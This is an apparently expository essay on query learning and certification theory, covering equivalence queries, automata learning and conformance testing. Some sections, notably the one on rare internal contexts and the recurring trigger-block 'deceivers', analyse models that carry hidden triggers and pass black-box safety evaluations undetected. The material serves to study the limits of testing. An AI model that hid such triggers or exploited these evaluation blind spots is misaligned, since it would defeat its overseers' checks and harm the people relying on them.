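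For the class of functions that accept exactly one input, the worst h accepts nothing. This h is outside the class, but Angluin's adversary answers as if it were the target, and a single member of the class remains only after 1,048,575 such answers. According to *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension*, the ordinary teaching dimension is enough to determine which classes are learnable from membership queries if fixing some input bits of a function always gives another function in the class. The example class doesn't meet this condition, because fixing a bit to a value that differs from the accepted input's produces the function that accepts nothing.

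A learner needs at least as many membership queries as the generalized teaching dimension, and at least log2|H|. About the product of the two is always enough, because the learner can repeatedly query a specifying set for the majority vote of all functions in the version space, even if that vote lies outside the class. If every answer matches the majority, at most one function is left. If some answer differs, it eliminates at least half of the functions. Bshouty gives a slightly better bound. For the cut-offs, the generalized teaching dimension is 2 and log2|H| is 20, so a learner needs between 20 and about 40 queries, and halving the range achieves 20.

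This procedure makes fast progress only when an answer disagrees with the majority vote. When there are many deceivers with disjoint errors, their majority vote matches the target on every input. A correct candidate therefore never disagrees with it, so the certifier has to query every input in the specifying set.

Hayashi and colleagues separate the two tasks in their account of learning. They call a query good if every possible answer eliminates a certain share of the remaining functions. A learner that knows the size of the target's description can succeed with good queries alone. If it does not know the size, it guesses one, finds the function of that size that fits the answers, and then has to certify that no other function, including a larger one, fits them too. Larger functions cause the same problem for certification as the spare gate does in a circuit.

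A certifier that has an oracle but no written rule may also have to identify the target. With the cut-offs, it can find the target's cut-off with 20 queries to the oracle and then check the candidate with two. Bshouty says that comparing two unknown functions takes exactly twice as many queries as learning one, which would be 40 here, but the 22-query strategy shows that this is only an upper bound. Adaptive queries help here, but they reduce only the number of queries to the oracle.

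### Certificates that a function is too complex

*How many queries are needed to learn?* (Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues, 1996) shows that a learner with membership and equivalence queries can identify a class with polynomially many queries exactly when the class has *polynomial certificates*. "Certificate" has a different meaning here from the one used so far. *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes* (Arias, Feigelson and colleagues, 2006) defines it as a set of labelled inputs that no function in the class fits. Such a set proves that the function that produced the labels is too complex for the class, whereas a certificate for a target proves that a candidate equals the target.

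For example, Arias and colleagues' method can show that a rule with eleven terms, each requiring certain bits to be 1, cannot be written with ten or fewer. For each term, the method uses the input in which only that term's bits are 1. The eleven-term rule accepts all eleven of these inputs. To do the same, a rule with at most ten terms would have to accept two of them through the same term. That term would then also accept the input whose only 1s are those the two share, which the eleven-term rule rejects. The eleven inputs and their 55 pairwise overlaps, 66 inputs in all, are therefore enough for the proof.

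If s is the largest number of inputs that such a proof requires for a class H, a learner with both membership and equivalence queries needs at least s queries, and s × log2|H| are enough. These bounds cover the number of queries, not computing time. *Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) gives an algorithm that uses polynomially many queries whenever any algorithm can.

When H allows eleven terms, a certifier needs at least 59,049 labelled examples to confirm the rule with ten separate groups of three bits. A learner that can make equivalence queries can identify the same rule from scratch with at most 78 × 330 = 25,740 queries. As the number of groups grows, the required number of examples grows exponentially, but the bound on queries grows only polynomially. The learner avoids exponential growth because it confirms its final hypothesis with one equivalence query instead of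 labelled examples.

### Rare internal contexts

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a related problem in which the evaluator must estimate how much harm a model will do in use, measured as an average loss between 0 and 1. The model has an internal yes/no state that depends on the input. It gives the same outputs as a safe model in the "no" state, but behaves differently in the "yes" state, where its expected loss changes by L. The "yes" state occurs on at most a fraction ε of test inputs, but on at least a fraction δ of the inputs in use. This can happen without concealment. In one of Srivastava's examples, the tests of a self-driving car include very little snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region.

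If the evaluator draws m test inputs at random, then with probability at least (1 − ε)^m none of them produces the "yes" state, and the safe and unsafe models give identical records. The true losses of the two models differ by at least δL, so any estimate based on such a record is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava therefore derives an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models.

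If ε is one in a million, δ is one in ten and L is 1, the expected error is at least 0.023 after 100,000 tests. After three million tests, this lower bound falls to 0.0012. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 random tests give a 95% chance of reaching, at least once, a state that occurs on one test input in a thousand.

For an evaluator that chooses its inputs, Srivastava assigns the "yes" state to a random set that contains each input with probability ε. The answers to earlier queries give no information about the next input. However the evaluator chooses its queries, m of them hit the set with probability at most mε, just as q queries expose a random deceiver with probability at most q/2^t. The expected error is therefore at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

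This result is much weaker because ε replaces δ. Srivastava explains that a random set covers, on average, the same share of the inputs in use as of any other inputs. The hidden harm is then tiny as well, since with ε at one in a million the bound is at most 0.00000025, and an evaluator that ignored the "yes" state would hardly be wrong. The proof also requires the inputs in use to be so varied that m queries cover a negligible share of them, because an evaluator that had tried them all could calculate the loss exactly.

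Large harm can go undetected by queries the evaluator chooses only if the inputs in use depend on a secret. Srivastava builds such a case from a trapdoor one-way function, which is hard to invert without a secret key. People with the key can produce the "yes" state on every request, but an evaluator with limited computing power almost never can, provided it cannot compute the function itself.

Block deceivers give the same result without cryptography. Suppose the trigger is a random t-bit pattern, and the people who know it include it in every input they send. Then δ is 1, but an evaluator with q queries finds the pattern with probability at most q/2^t, regardless of its computing power.

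Srivastava's bounds assume that the model's outputs outside the "yes" state reveal no information and that the evaluator does not know which inputs the model will receive in use. The bounds also concern models built to be as hard to evaluate as possible, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

### What prior knowledge buys

A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. The bound for random testing then no longer applies, and a few dozen drives in snow may reveal more than a million ordinary drives would.

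The oracle must be able to judge the chosen inputs, though. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) recalls an experiment in which a learning algorithm generated images of handwritten characters that people often found meaningless. Keeping queries close to natural examples avoids this problem but can remove the advantage of choosing inputs. Some simple rules, for example, remain exponentially hard to learn robustly even with membership queries near the training points.

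Prior knowledge changes the bound for random deceivers. If the certifier can assign a probability to each deceiver, it does best to use its q queries to test for the q most likely ones. If there is a deviation and a thousand patterns account for 90% of the probability, a thousand queries will expose it nine times out of ten. If the other 10% is spread evenly over about 2^64 patterns, a billion more queries raise the chance of success by only about five trillionths. Someone who knows which patterns the certifier suspects can also use a different one.

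Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested an educated guess of this kind on Transformers that they had trained to recognise correct sums. Their full test combined each pair of numbers with the correct sum and with every wrong sum that differs from it in one bit. A targeted test kept only the correct sum and the three wrong sums that differ from it in one of the three highest bits. This left 4 inputs per pair, out of 10 for 8-bit numbers, 12 for 10-bit numbers and 14 for 12-bit numbers. The targeted test contained 100%, 90.3% and 80.0%, respectively, of the inputs on which at least one model had failed.

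A random input from the targeted test was therefore about 2.5 to 2.8 times as likely to be one of these failures as one from the full test. This improvement is useful but small compared with the exponential numbers above. One of the faulty 12-bit models made no errors on the targeted inputs, so even the entire targeted test would not have exposed it.

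## What an oracle that returns counterexamples adds

A certifier that chooses its own inputs must find one that exposes the deviation. With an equivalence query, the oracle does this search instead. In Angluin's definition, the oracle may return any counterexample, so a learning method must work whichever ones it returns.

A certifier needs only one equivalence query. It exposes even a deceiver with a random 64-bit trigger, because the oracle has to return an input on which the deceiver errs. Counterexamples from a trusted verifier, which Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggested trying, therefore avoid the exponential bound on labelled examples. However, the verifier now has the difficult task of finding the deviation or establishing that there is none.

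### Where the answer could come from

Anyone can check a "no" by running the candidate on the counterexample and comparing its output with the right answer, but the certifier has to trust a "yes". An oracle that can only run the candidate on chosen inputs needs at least cert(f*, H) runs to justify a "yes", just as the certifier would. To justify it with fewer runs, the oracle needs another kind of access, such as the weights, which a solver can use to search for a counterexample.

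Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, give one reason, for rules of the form "whatever has properties A also has properties B". If a proposed rule is false, the counterexample is a real case that breaks it, and an expert may well remember one. If the proposed rules are too permissive, the counterexample is a combination of properties that never occurs. People find it hard to describe things that do not exist, and a program can't look them up in a database.

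The recognizer for binary addition has the same problem. The deceiver that accepts any value as the sum when a is 37 errs only on false equations, such as 37 + 5 = 400. Checking it against a list of correct additions will therefore never produce a counterexample, however long the list is.

### Random testing as a substitute

Angluin's practical replacement for the oracle is a test on random labelled inputs. If the hypothesis gets one wrong, that input serves as the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the method proceeds as if the oracle had replied "yes". For the i-th query, the number of samples is

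q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

A hypothesis with an error rate of at least ε passes q samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). For q = q_i, this is at most δ/2^i. Summed over all rounds, these bounds limit the chance of ever accepting such a hypothesis to at most δ. The number of samples grows with i because, if every round used the same test, a long enough series of bad hypotheses would eventually include one that passed.

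The formula is still used for neural networks. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces an earlier method, which relied partly on searching the internal state of a recurrent network, with this formula. The new method needs only the network's accept or reject decisions, so it works on any architecture.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 0.01, the first query takes 5,298,318 samples, the tenth about 11.5 million and the hundredth about 73.9 million. A hundred rounds take about 4 billion samples in total, because the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives this quadratic growth for one learning method. Allowing the i-th round to fail with probability δ/(i(i + 1)) instead of δ/2^i avoids much of the growth. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, and the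 hundredth query takes only 13.8 million samples.

The next table gives the chance that various faulty models pass the first of these tests, if the samples are uniformly random.

| Deviation | Share of inputs it affects | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 16-bit numbers, wrong on ties | 1 in 65,536 | less than 10^−35 |
| Wrong throughout a 20-bit trigger block | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.6% |
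| Wrong throughout a 24-bit trigger block | 1 in 16.8 million | 73% |
| Comparison of 32-bit numbers, wrong on ties | 1 in 4.3 billion | 99.9% |
| Wrong throughout a 64-bit trigger block | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | all but certain |

The cases that are likely to pass do not violate the guarantee, which covers only error rates of at least one in a million. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts this kind of guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct), with the exact identification that a true equivalence oracle makes possible.

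The guarantee can even cover a useless model. For the recognizer of sums of 32-bit numbers, a candidate that rejects every input passes the first test with a probability of 99.9%, because only one in 8.6 billion random inputs is a correct sum. Borchmann and colleagues make the same point about sparse data, where a set of rules that allows nothing has an exponentially small error. They therefore also use a stricter measure, which compares the conclusions that follow from the learned rules and from the correct rules, given random starting assumptions.

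A simpler remedy for the addition recognizer is to make half of the test inputs correct sums. But no distribution protects against every deceiver. If 2^t deceivers err on disjoint sets of inputs, the probabilities of those sets add up to at most 1 under any distribution, so at least one deceiver has an error rate of at most 2^−t.

### Test, repair and test again

A developer whose model fails a test usually wants to repair it and try again. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalence queries to model this cycle. A company deploys a language model, users flag some of its responses, and the company updates the model and redeploys it. Each deployed version is a query, and each flagged response is a counterexample. The cycle ends when users stop flagging responses, which may happen before the model is exactly right. The main question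 is how many rounds this takes.

The number of equivalence queries needed depends heavily on how the oracle picks counterexamples, even for a very simple class. Suppose the target accepts exactly one of n possible codes, and the learner has to find out which. Each time the learner proposes a wrong code, a hostile oracle can return that same code as a counterexample, because the target rejects it. This rules out only that code, so the learner may need n − 1 queries.

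If the oracle picks a counterexample uniformly at random, each wrong proposal has a 50% chance of revealing the true code, because the proposal and the target disagree on exactly two inputs, the proposed code and the true one. The learner therefore needs at most three queries on average, including the one that confirms the answer, however many codes there are.

This count leaves out the work of finding the counterexample. With 64-bit codes, a wrong proposal errs on 2 of 1.8 × 10^19 inputs, so finding an error by random testing takes about 2^63 tries. Angluin shows that a PAC guarantee requires far fewer samples, a number that grows only linearly with the length of the code. If none of the samples is the true code, the learner outputs any code it has not yet seen. The output may be wrong, but with high probability, that code and the true one have a total probability of at most ε under the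 sampling distribution.

### Counterexamples chosen without taking sides

The example with random counterexamples is a case of a general result. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) proved in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that a learner can identify any function in a finite class H with at most log2|H| queries on average if the oracle draws its counterexamples at random from a known distribution.

Braverman and colleagues extend this to what they call *symmetric* counterexample generators, which would pick the same counterexample, or pick with the same probabilities, if the hypothesis and target traded places. Choosing at random is symmetric, and so is returning the first disagreement in a fixed list of inputs, or the simplest disagreement by some fixed measure. The hostile oracle is not symmetric, because it always returns the proposed code and would return the other code if the hypothesis and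 target traded places.

Their bound depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of H, which is defined using trees with an input at each branching point and one branch for each of two possible answers. All paths from top to bottom must have the same length, and for every path, some function in H must give exactly the answers along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. For the codes it is 1, because an "accept" answer to any input leaves only one function, so no further input has two possible answers. For the 2^20 cut-offs on a score it is 20, and the tree is the halving search.

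Gourdeau shows that the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log2|H|, which is 3.2 million for the network with 200,000 parameters of 16 bits. Littlestone introduced the dimension to count mistakes in online prediction, where a learner labels inputs one at a time and sees the correct label after each. *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (Karchmer, 2023) describes that setting as equivalent to exact learning from equivalence queries alone.

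If H is finite and has Littlestone dimension d, then for every symmetric generator some learner needs at most 2d + 1 queries on average. For every such class, some symmetric generator also forces every learner to make at least d/2 queries on average, so the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

The proof of the upper bound treats each round as a game. The learner picks a hypothesis h and an opponent picks the target c, both from the version space. The opponent's payoff is the probability that the counterexample leaves a version space whose dimension is still d. Any input x on which h and c disagree splits the version space into two parts, one for each answer to x. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because placing x above their two trees would give a tree of depth d + 1 for the whole space. So if x leaves the dimension at d when c is the target, it lowers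 the dimension when h and c swap roles.

The generator picks x with the same probabilities for (h, c) and (c, h), so the two payoffs add up to at most 1. If the learner knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks its target, it could pick its hypothesis with the same probabilities and fail with probability at most 1/2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, the learner therefore has one random strategy that achieves this bound against every target. The dimension then drops with probability at least 1/2 in each round, so each drop takes at most two rounds on average. One more query confirms the final hypothesis.

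For the lower bound, the generator follows the deepest tree and returns the first input on which the hypothesis and target give different answers. If the target is a random path, the learner's guess matches it for one more level with probability 1/2, for two more with probability 1/4, and so on. Each round therefore advances the learner by at most two levels on average.

### Missing labels and infinite classes

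Users often flag a response as wrong without supplying the right one. This makes no difference when the only answers are yes and no. With k possible answers, Braverman and colleagues show that on the order of d × k × log k queries are enough and that some classes need that many. In their hard example, a counterexample rules out only about one in k of the remaining functions. A certifier with a trusted oracle avoids these extra queries because it can look up the right answer to any flagged input.

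The bound fails for infinite classes. Suppose the counterexamples in the search for a code come from a skewed distribution. If there are finitely many codes, the learner can propose the least likely one that remains. The oracle is then at least as likely to return the true code as the proposed one, so the learner still succeeds quickly. If the codes are all the positive whole numbers and number m has probability 2^−m, there is no least likely code. When the learner proposes 3 and the target is 50, the oracle returns 50 only about once in 140 trillion times. An opponent can make the search as long as it likes by choosing a large enough target, although the Littlestone dimension is still 1.

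This objection doesn't apply to networks with finite precision, because they can compute only finitely many functions. But the learner also has to know the generator's probabilities, and a company doesn't know which errors its users will notice and report. Braverman and colleagues leave open how well a learner could do with only samples from the distribution.

### Why retraining is different

These bounds apply to *proper* learners, which propose only functions from H. Angluin had shown that a learner that can propose any function needs at most log2|H| queries, even against a hostile oracle, because it can propose the majority vote of the version space. For the codes, the majority vote accepts nothing, so the only possible counterexample is the true code.

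Braverman and colleagues exclude such proposals partly because updates to a deployed model normally change its parameters but not its architecture. A majority vote can also be meaningless. Suppose the task is to rank A, B and C, and the remaining rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority puts A before B, B before C and C before A, which is not a ranking.

Retraining a network by gradient descent is proper in this sense, but the bound does not transfer to it.

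The theorem shows that some rule for choosing the next hypothesis works well. That rule keeps track of every function that fits the counterexamples so far, computes the Littlestone dimension of many subsets of these functions and solves a game over all of them. Gourdeau notes that computing these dimensions could take a great deal of computation in general, and a class of up to 2^3,200,000 functions is far too large for any such calculation. Gradient descent instead makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error on the training data. Nothing guarantees that the new model still gets the earlier counterexamples right, or that its remaining errors match those of the hypothesis the rule would have chosen.

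A repair method can need many queries even if it never repeats an old error. Suppose H consists of the target and 2^t deceivers with disjoint errors. Its Littlestone dimension is 1, so the right rule for choosing hypotheses needs at most three queries on average. But a counterexample to one deceiver is consistent with all the others, so a method that moves to another deceiver after each repair can go through all 2^t of them, even if the counterexamples are random. Whether real training behaves like this is an empirical question, and I don't think the theorem gives us reason to assume that it doesn't.

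### When counterexamples give too little away

For some classes, a wrong hypothesis is easy to correct even when the oracle chooses the least helpful counterexamples. Angluin considers rules made of several conditions that must all hold. Each condition mentions at most k of the n input bits and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. The learner starts with every possible condition, so its first hypothesis is too strict. Every counterexample is an input that the target accepts, and the learner deletes each condition that this input violates. It never deletes a condition that the target requires, and it deletes at least one per round, so it finishes within (2n + 1)^k queries. For 64 bits and k = 2, that is at most 16,641 queries.

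*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that, without the limit on k, no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from equivalence queries alone if its hypotheses must have the same form. The same holds for finite-state machines, context-free grammars and rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which accept an input if it satisfies at least one of several terms. The proofs do not depend on any unproven assumption about computation.

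They use what Angluin calls *approximate fingerprints*. For every hypothesis of moderate size, there is an input on which almost all possible targets disagree with it. If the oracle returns that input, the learner can rule out only the few targets that agree with the hypothesis there. After polynomially many such queries, most of the targets still remain. The proposed code in the earlier example is such a fingerprint, since only one function in the class accepts it.

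For DNF rules, Angluin picks a family of targets of which nearly all reject any given input with very few ones and accept any given input with very few zeros. No DNF hypothesis of moderate size can match this behavior on all such inputs. On n-bit inputs, a hypothesis with t terms either accepts some input with at most √n ones or rejects some input with at most 1 + √n log2 t zeros. With 10,000 bits and 1,024 terms, this means at most 100 ones or at most 1,001 zeros. The oracle returns that input, the fingerprint, as its counterexample. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) shows that even rules with about log n terms cannot be learned efficiently this way if the hypotheses must also be DNF rules.

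Several polynomial-time methods learn those short DNF rules from membership and equivalence queries together. Angluin's L* algorithm does the same for finite-state machines, which cannot be learned in polynomial time from either type of query alone. A developer with a trusted oracle can normally also ask for the right answer to any chosen input, so the negative results are less discouraging for repair than they look. Those results also depend on adversarially chosen counterexamples and on the form of the hypotheses, and Angluin stresses that they do not rule out PAC learning.

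### Circuits and the cost of computation

Counterexamples alone provide enough information to learn any circuit of moderate size if the hypotheses may be larger than the target. The difficulty is computing the next hypothesis. Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996), in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, show that a learner with equivalence queries and an *NP oracle* can learn these circuits in polynomial time on average. With an NP oracle, the learner can find out in one step whether a problem has a solution, as long as solutions to that problem are easy to check.

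Their method approximates the majority vote, because an exact vote would need every circuit that fits the counterexamples so far, and there can be exponentially many. The learner instead uses the NP oracle to draw a random sample of these circuits. Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, explains that the majority vote of polynomially many is a good enough substitute. Each counterexample then rules out a substantial share of the remaining circuits. For a target with s gates and n inputs, the hypotheses have on the order of sn + n log n gates.

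The same method learns DNF rules using hypotheses with one more layer of gates, and Angluin's negative result shows that this extra layer is necessary. Tamon, a co-author of the 1996 paper, lists as an open problem whether polynomial-time learning is possible without the NP oracle. For circuits, there is strong cryptographic evidence that it is not.

An NP oracle could also answer the certifier's own equivalence query, provided that the certifier has the candidate's weights and a program for the target. Whether the two differ on some input is an NP question, because the certifier can check a proposed input by running both. If the certifier can only run the candidate, the NP oracle does not help, since the lower bound of cert(f*, H) queries holds even for a certifier with unlimited computing power.

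## Finite-state models and how long the test inputs must be

If inputs have a fixed number of bits, a certifier can in principle try them all. But many specifications don't limit the length of inputs. A program that adds numbers, for example, should work for numbers of any length, so a certifier that can only run it needs some reason to think that finitely many tests are enough. Finite automata are the best models for finding such a reason, because their theory gives exact answers.

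A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed set of states and starts in one of them. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol it reads. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. For example, three states are enough to check whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is divisible by three. The states stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2. Each 1 moves the automaton to the next remainder, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

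### Learning an automaton with L*

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which identifies an unknown automaton from membership and equivalence queries. As Leucker explains in *Learning meets Verification*, the learner fills in a table with a row for each string it has considered and a column for each ending it might add. Each entry records whether the target accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending. If two rows differ, their strings must lead to different states, because adding the same ending to both gives different answers. The learner treats identical rows as the same state until it finds evidence against this.

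If the target accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the learner's first hypothesis is already right. A target that accepts strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three shows more of the algorithm. The learner starts with a table whose only row and only column are labelled with the empty string, ε. The target accepts ε and 0 but rejects 1, so 1 leads to a new state and gets its own row. The target also rejects 10 and 11, so these look the same as 1. Adding a symbol to either row's string now gives a string that matches an existing row, so the table is *closed* and the learner can build a hypothesis. This hypothesis has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no 1s.

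The equivalence oracle might return 111, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner adds rows for 11 and 111. The rows for 1 and 11 are still identical, but appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The table is therefore not *consistent*. The learner adds a column for the ending 1, which distinguishes 1 from 11.

| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
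|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | remainder 0 |
| 1 | reject | reject | remainder 1 |
| 11 | reject | accept | remainder 2 |
| 111 | accept | reject | remainder 0 |

Every one-symbol extension of these strings matches one of the three distinct rows, so the new hypothesis has three states. The oracle confirms this hypothesis. The whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

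For a target with n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, since each hypothesis has more states than the one before and none has more than n. It uses at most on the order of pn²m membership queries, where p is the alphabet size and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

A certifier could run L* on the candidate and compare the resulting automaton with the specification. The comparison is easy when both automata are known, but the last step of L* still needs an oracle to confirm that the hypothesis matches the candidate.

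### Replacing the oracle with a test suite

Engineers replace the equivalence query with *conformance testing*, which compares a known automaton with a black box on a finite list of inputs. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that a faulty machine can behave correctly up to the length of the longest test and fail on longer inputs. The tester must therefore specify a *fault domain*, the set of machines that the black box might be, which is the same as the hypothesis class H. A test suite that is *complete* for a fault domain is a certificate.

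The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most k more states than the specification. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to build complete test suites for it in the 1970s, the *W-method*. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a string that leads to each state of the specification. For divisibility by three, these can be ε, 1 and 11.
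2. Choose a set of endings such that any two states give different answers for at least one of them. Here ε and 1 are enough.
3. Form every string that starts with one of the strings from step 1, continues with any sequence of up to k + 1 symbols, and finishes with one of the endings from step 2.
4. Run the candidate on all these strings and compare its answers with those of the specification.

With k = 0, the example gives 11 different strings. If the candidate answers all of them correctly, ε, 1 and 11 must lead to three different states, because those states respond differently to the endings. By assumption, the candidate has no other states. The tests with one symbol in the middle then check that each of the six transitions leads to the right state. If the candidate may have k extra states, a faulty state might be k steps away from the known ones, so the middle part must be long enough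 to reach that state and check the transitions out of it.

The next table shows how quickly the suite grows. The right-hand column is for another three-state automaton, which reads decimal digits and checks whether the number is divisible by three. The figures are upper limits because they count some strings more than once.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests with 2 symbols | Tests with 10 symbols |
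|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 66 |
| 5 | 762 | 6.7 million |
| 10 | 24,570 | 6.7 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 25.2 million | 6.7 × 10^21 |

The number of tests is polynomial in the size of the specification but grows in proportion to p^(k+1), where p is the number of input symbols and k is the number of extra states the implementation may have. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a tester can normally justify a small k, since each yes/no variable added to a program can double its number of states. Adding ten such variables to a three-state program can give it 3,072 states. Then k is 3,069, and the W-method needs more than 2^3070 tests even with two input symbols.

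### The combination lock

No choice of tests can avoid this growth. The standard proof uses a *combination lock*, an automaton with n states that responds normally until it receives one particular sequence of n − 1 symbols, and then stops responding. A wrong symbol along the way sends it back to the start.

Peled and colleagues consider a tester who has to find out whether a machine with at most n states and p input symbols can ever stop responding. One such machine is a combination lock that stops responding only after a particular sequence of n−1 symbols. There are p^(n−1) possible combinations, and each symbol the tester enters completes at most one of them. If the tester enters fewer than p^(n−1) symbols and the machine always responds, at least one combination is still untried, and a lock with that combination would have given the same responses. The tester therefore can't rule out that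 the machine is such a lock. For a ten-key pad and an eight-digit combination, the tester needs at least 100 million keystrokes, although the lock has only nine states.

The lock resembles the deceivers with a trigger block, but limiting the candidate's size helps more for automata. A threshold circuit can detect a trigger of any length with one spare gate, while an automaton needs another state for every symbol of the combination. If the correct machine has one state, a lock with k extra states can have a combination of at most k symbols.

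Peled and colleagues call these locks "rather pathological" and compare them with machines whose transitions and outputs are random. In almost all such machines with l states, every reachable state can be reached in about log l steps, and even shorter strings tell any two states apart. If such a machine has an error, a test of polynomial length finds it. But if it has no error, the tester still needs exponentially many tests to rule out a larger machine that has behaved the same way so far.

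### Larger fault domains

The W-method guarantees more than its inventors proved. Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the candidate's number of states with a requirement that every state be reachable by one of the strings from step 1 followed by at most k further symbols. They show that the W-method's test suite is also complete for this fault domain. In the example with two symbols and k = 10, the original guarantee covers machines with up to 13 states, whereas the new one covers some with 4,095.

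This result answers Hennie's 1964 challenge to design practical tests for machines whose number of states may increase appreciably. It makes the assumption about extra states more plausible, because a programming error may well add many states, all within a few steps of normal operation. It does not help with a long combination lock, whose last state is many steps from the start. The H, SPY and SPYH methods also generate complete test suites, but they do not always give the stronger guarantee.

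Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to automata that can move to several states at once and to weighted automata, which assign each string a whole number instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) covers machines whose inputs come from a very large or infinite set, such as all whole numbers. These machines' transitions depend on conditions like "the input is greater than 5", so a finite set of inputs can represent the rest. The guarantee still holds only for machines with at most m distinguishable states.

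### Checking a property of an unknown machine

A specification may require only a certain property, for example that a train's doors never open while it is moving. Peled and colleagues use the term *black-box checking* for testing whether a machine with unknown structure has such a property. Their method combines L* with the W-method.

L* first builds a hypothesis by querying the candidate. The hypothesis is a known automaton, so a program can search it for a violation of the property. If the program finds one, the tester tries the same input on the candidate. If the candidate also violates the property, the tester has found a real fault. If not, the candidate behaves differently from the hypothesis, and L* gets a counterexample without needing an oracle. If the hypothesis contains no violation, the tester compares it with the candidate using the W-method, first allowing no extra states,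 then one, and so on up to the assumed limit of n.

If the candidate actually has l states, the time to find a violation grows with p^l, and confirming that there is none takes additional time that grows with p^(n−l+1). With two symbols (p = 2), ten actual states (l = 10) and a limit of 30 (n = 30), these factors are 1,024 and about 2.1 million. A high limit therefore adds little time if the candidate is faulty but a great deal if it is correct.

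Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues observe that in most applications of automata learning, researchers don't follow this plan and instead search for violations only at the end, when they can find no more counterexamples to the latest hypothesis.

Testing hypotheses is also the slowest part of learning in practice (Catshoek, 2021, *Exploiting structure in counterexamples to speed up equivalence checking*). Catshoek's method first tries variations of earlier counterexamples and uses the W-method if they reveal nothing. In the same time, it found up to 26 times as many states as the W-method alone. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) reduces the number of tests by making assumptions about how real systems behave, such as that most inputs in most states lead to an error or have no effect. These methods can find faults sooner, but a guarantee still requires either running the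 full test suite or believing that the assumptions hold.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) applied such methods to Sancus, a security architecture for small networked devices that includes a formally verified mechanism for protecting a program's secrets. Their tool learned automata from the real system and found two new mismatches between the verified model and the implementation, both of which an attacker could exploit. It also rediscovered all but one of the mismatches that other researchers had found by hand. If the tool finds no attack, though, it provides only statistical confidence that there is none.

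### Agreement up to a given length

The W-method uses the structure of the specification to choose its tests. A simpler approach is to try every string up to a certain length. If two automata with at most n states each are not equivalent, some string of at most 2n − 1 symbols distinguishes them, so testing every string up to that length is enough.

The proof pools the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, and starts with all of them in one group. Two states are separated whenever some string up to the current maximum length gets different responses from them. Each time the maximum length increases by one, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be at most 2n groups, so there are at most 2n − 1 rounds of splitting. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that, the automata agree on strings of every length.

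For ten states each and two symbols, the limit is 19 symbols, and there are 524,288 strings of that length. If the certifier knows the specification and assumes that the candidate also has at most ten states, the W-method needs at most 300 tests. With 100 states each, the limit is only 199 symbols, but there are about 8 × 10^59 strings of that length. Testing every string up to the limit would prove agreement at every length, but it can be impossible because there are too many strings.

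### Transformers that can count

A similar limit would be useful for Transformers, which also process strings of varying length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study this with *C-RASP*, a small programming language closely related to Transformers. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many symbols so far meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a constant. The conditions can themselves contain counts, and the depth of this nesting corresponds to the number of layers in a Transformer.

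For example, a program with one layer can check whether a string has more a's than b's. A program with two layers can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep, which means that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end.

Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take a size limit for C-RASP programs and return an input length that is always enough to tell different programs apart, even if the programs have only two layers. The proof relies on Matiyasevich's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

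Any equation of this kind can be broken down into additions and multiplications, which a C-RASP program can check by counting. For example, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY. The program checks that each group of z's is as long as the group of x's at the start, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. The capital letters cancel the earlier z's in the count, so the program can compare each new group separately. Yang and colleagues join such strings to obtain a two-layer program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

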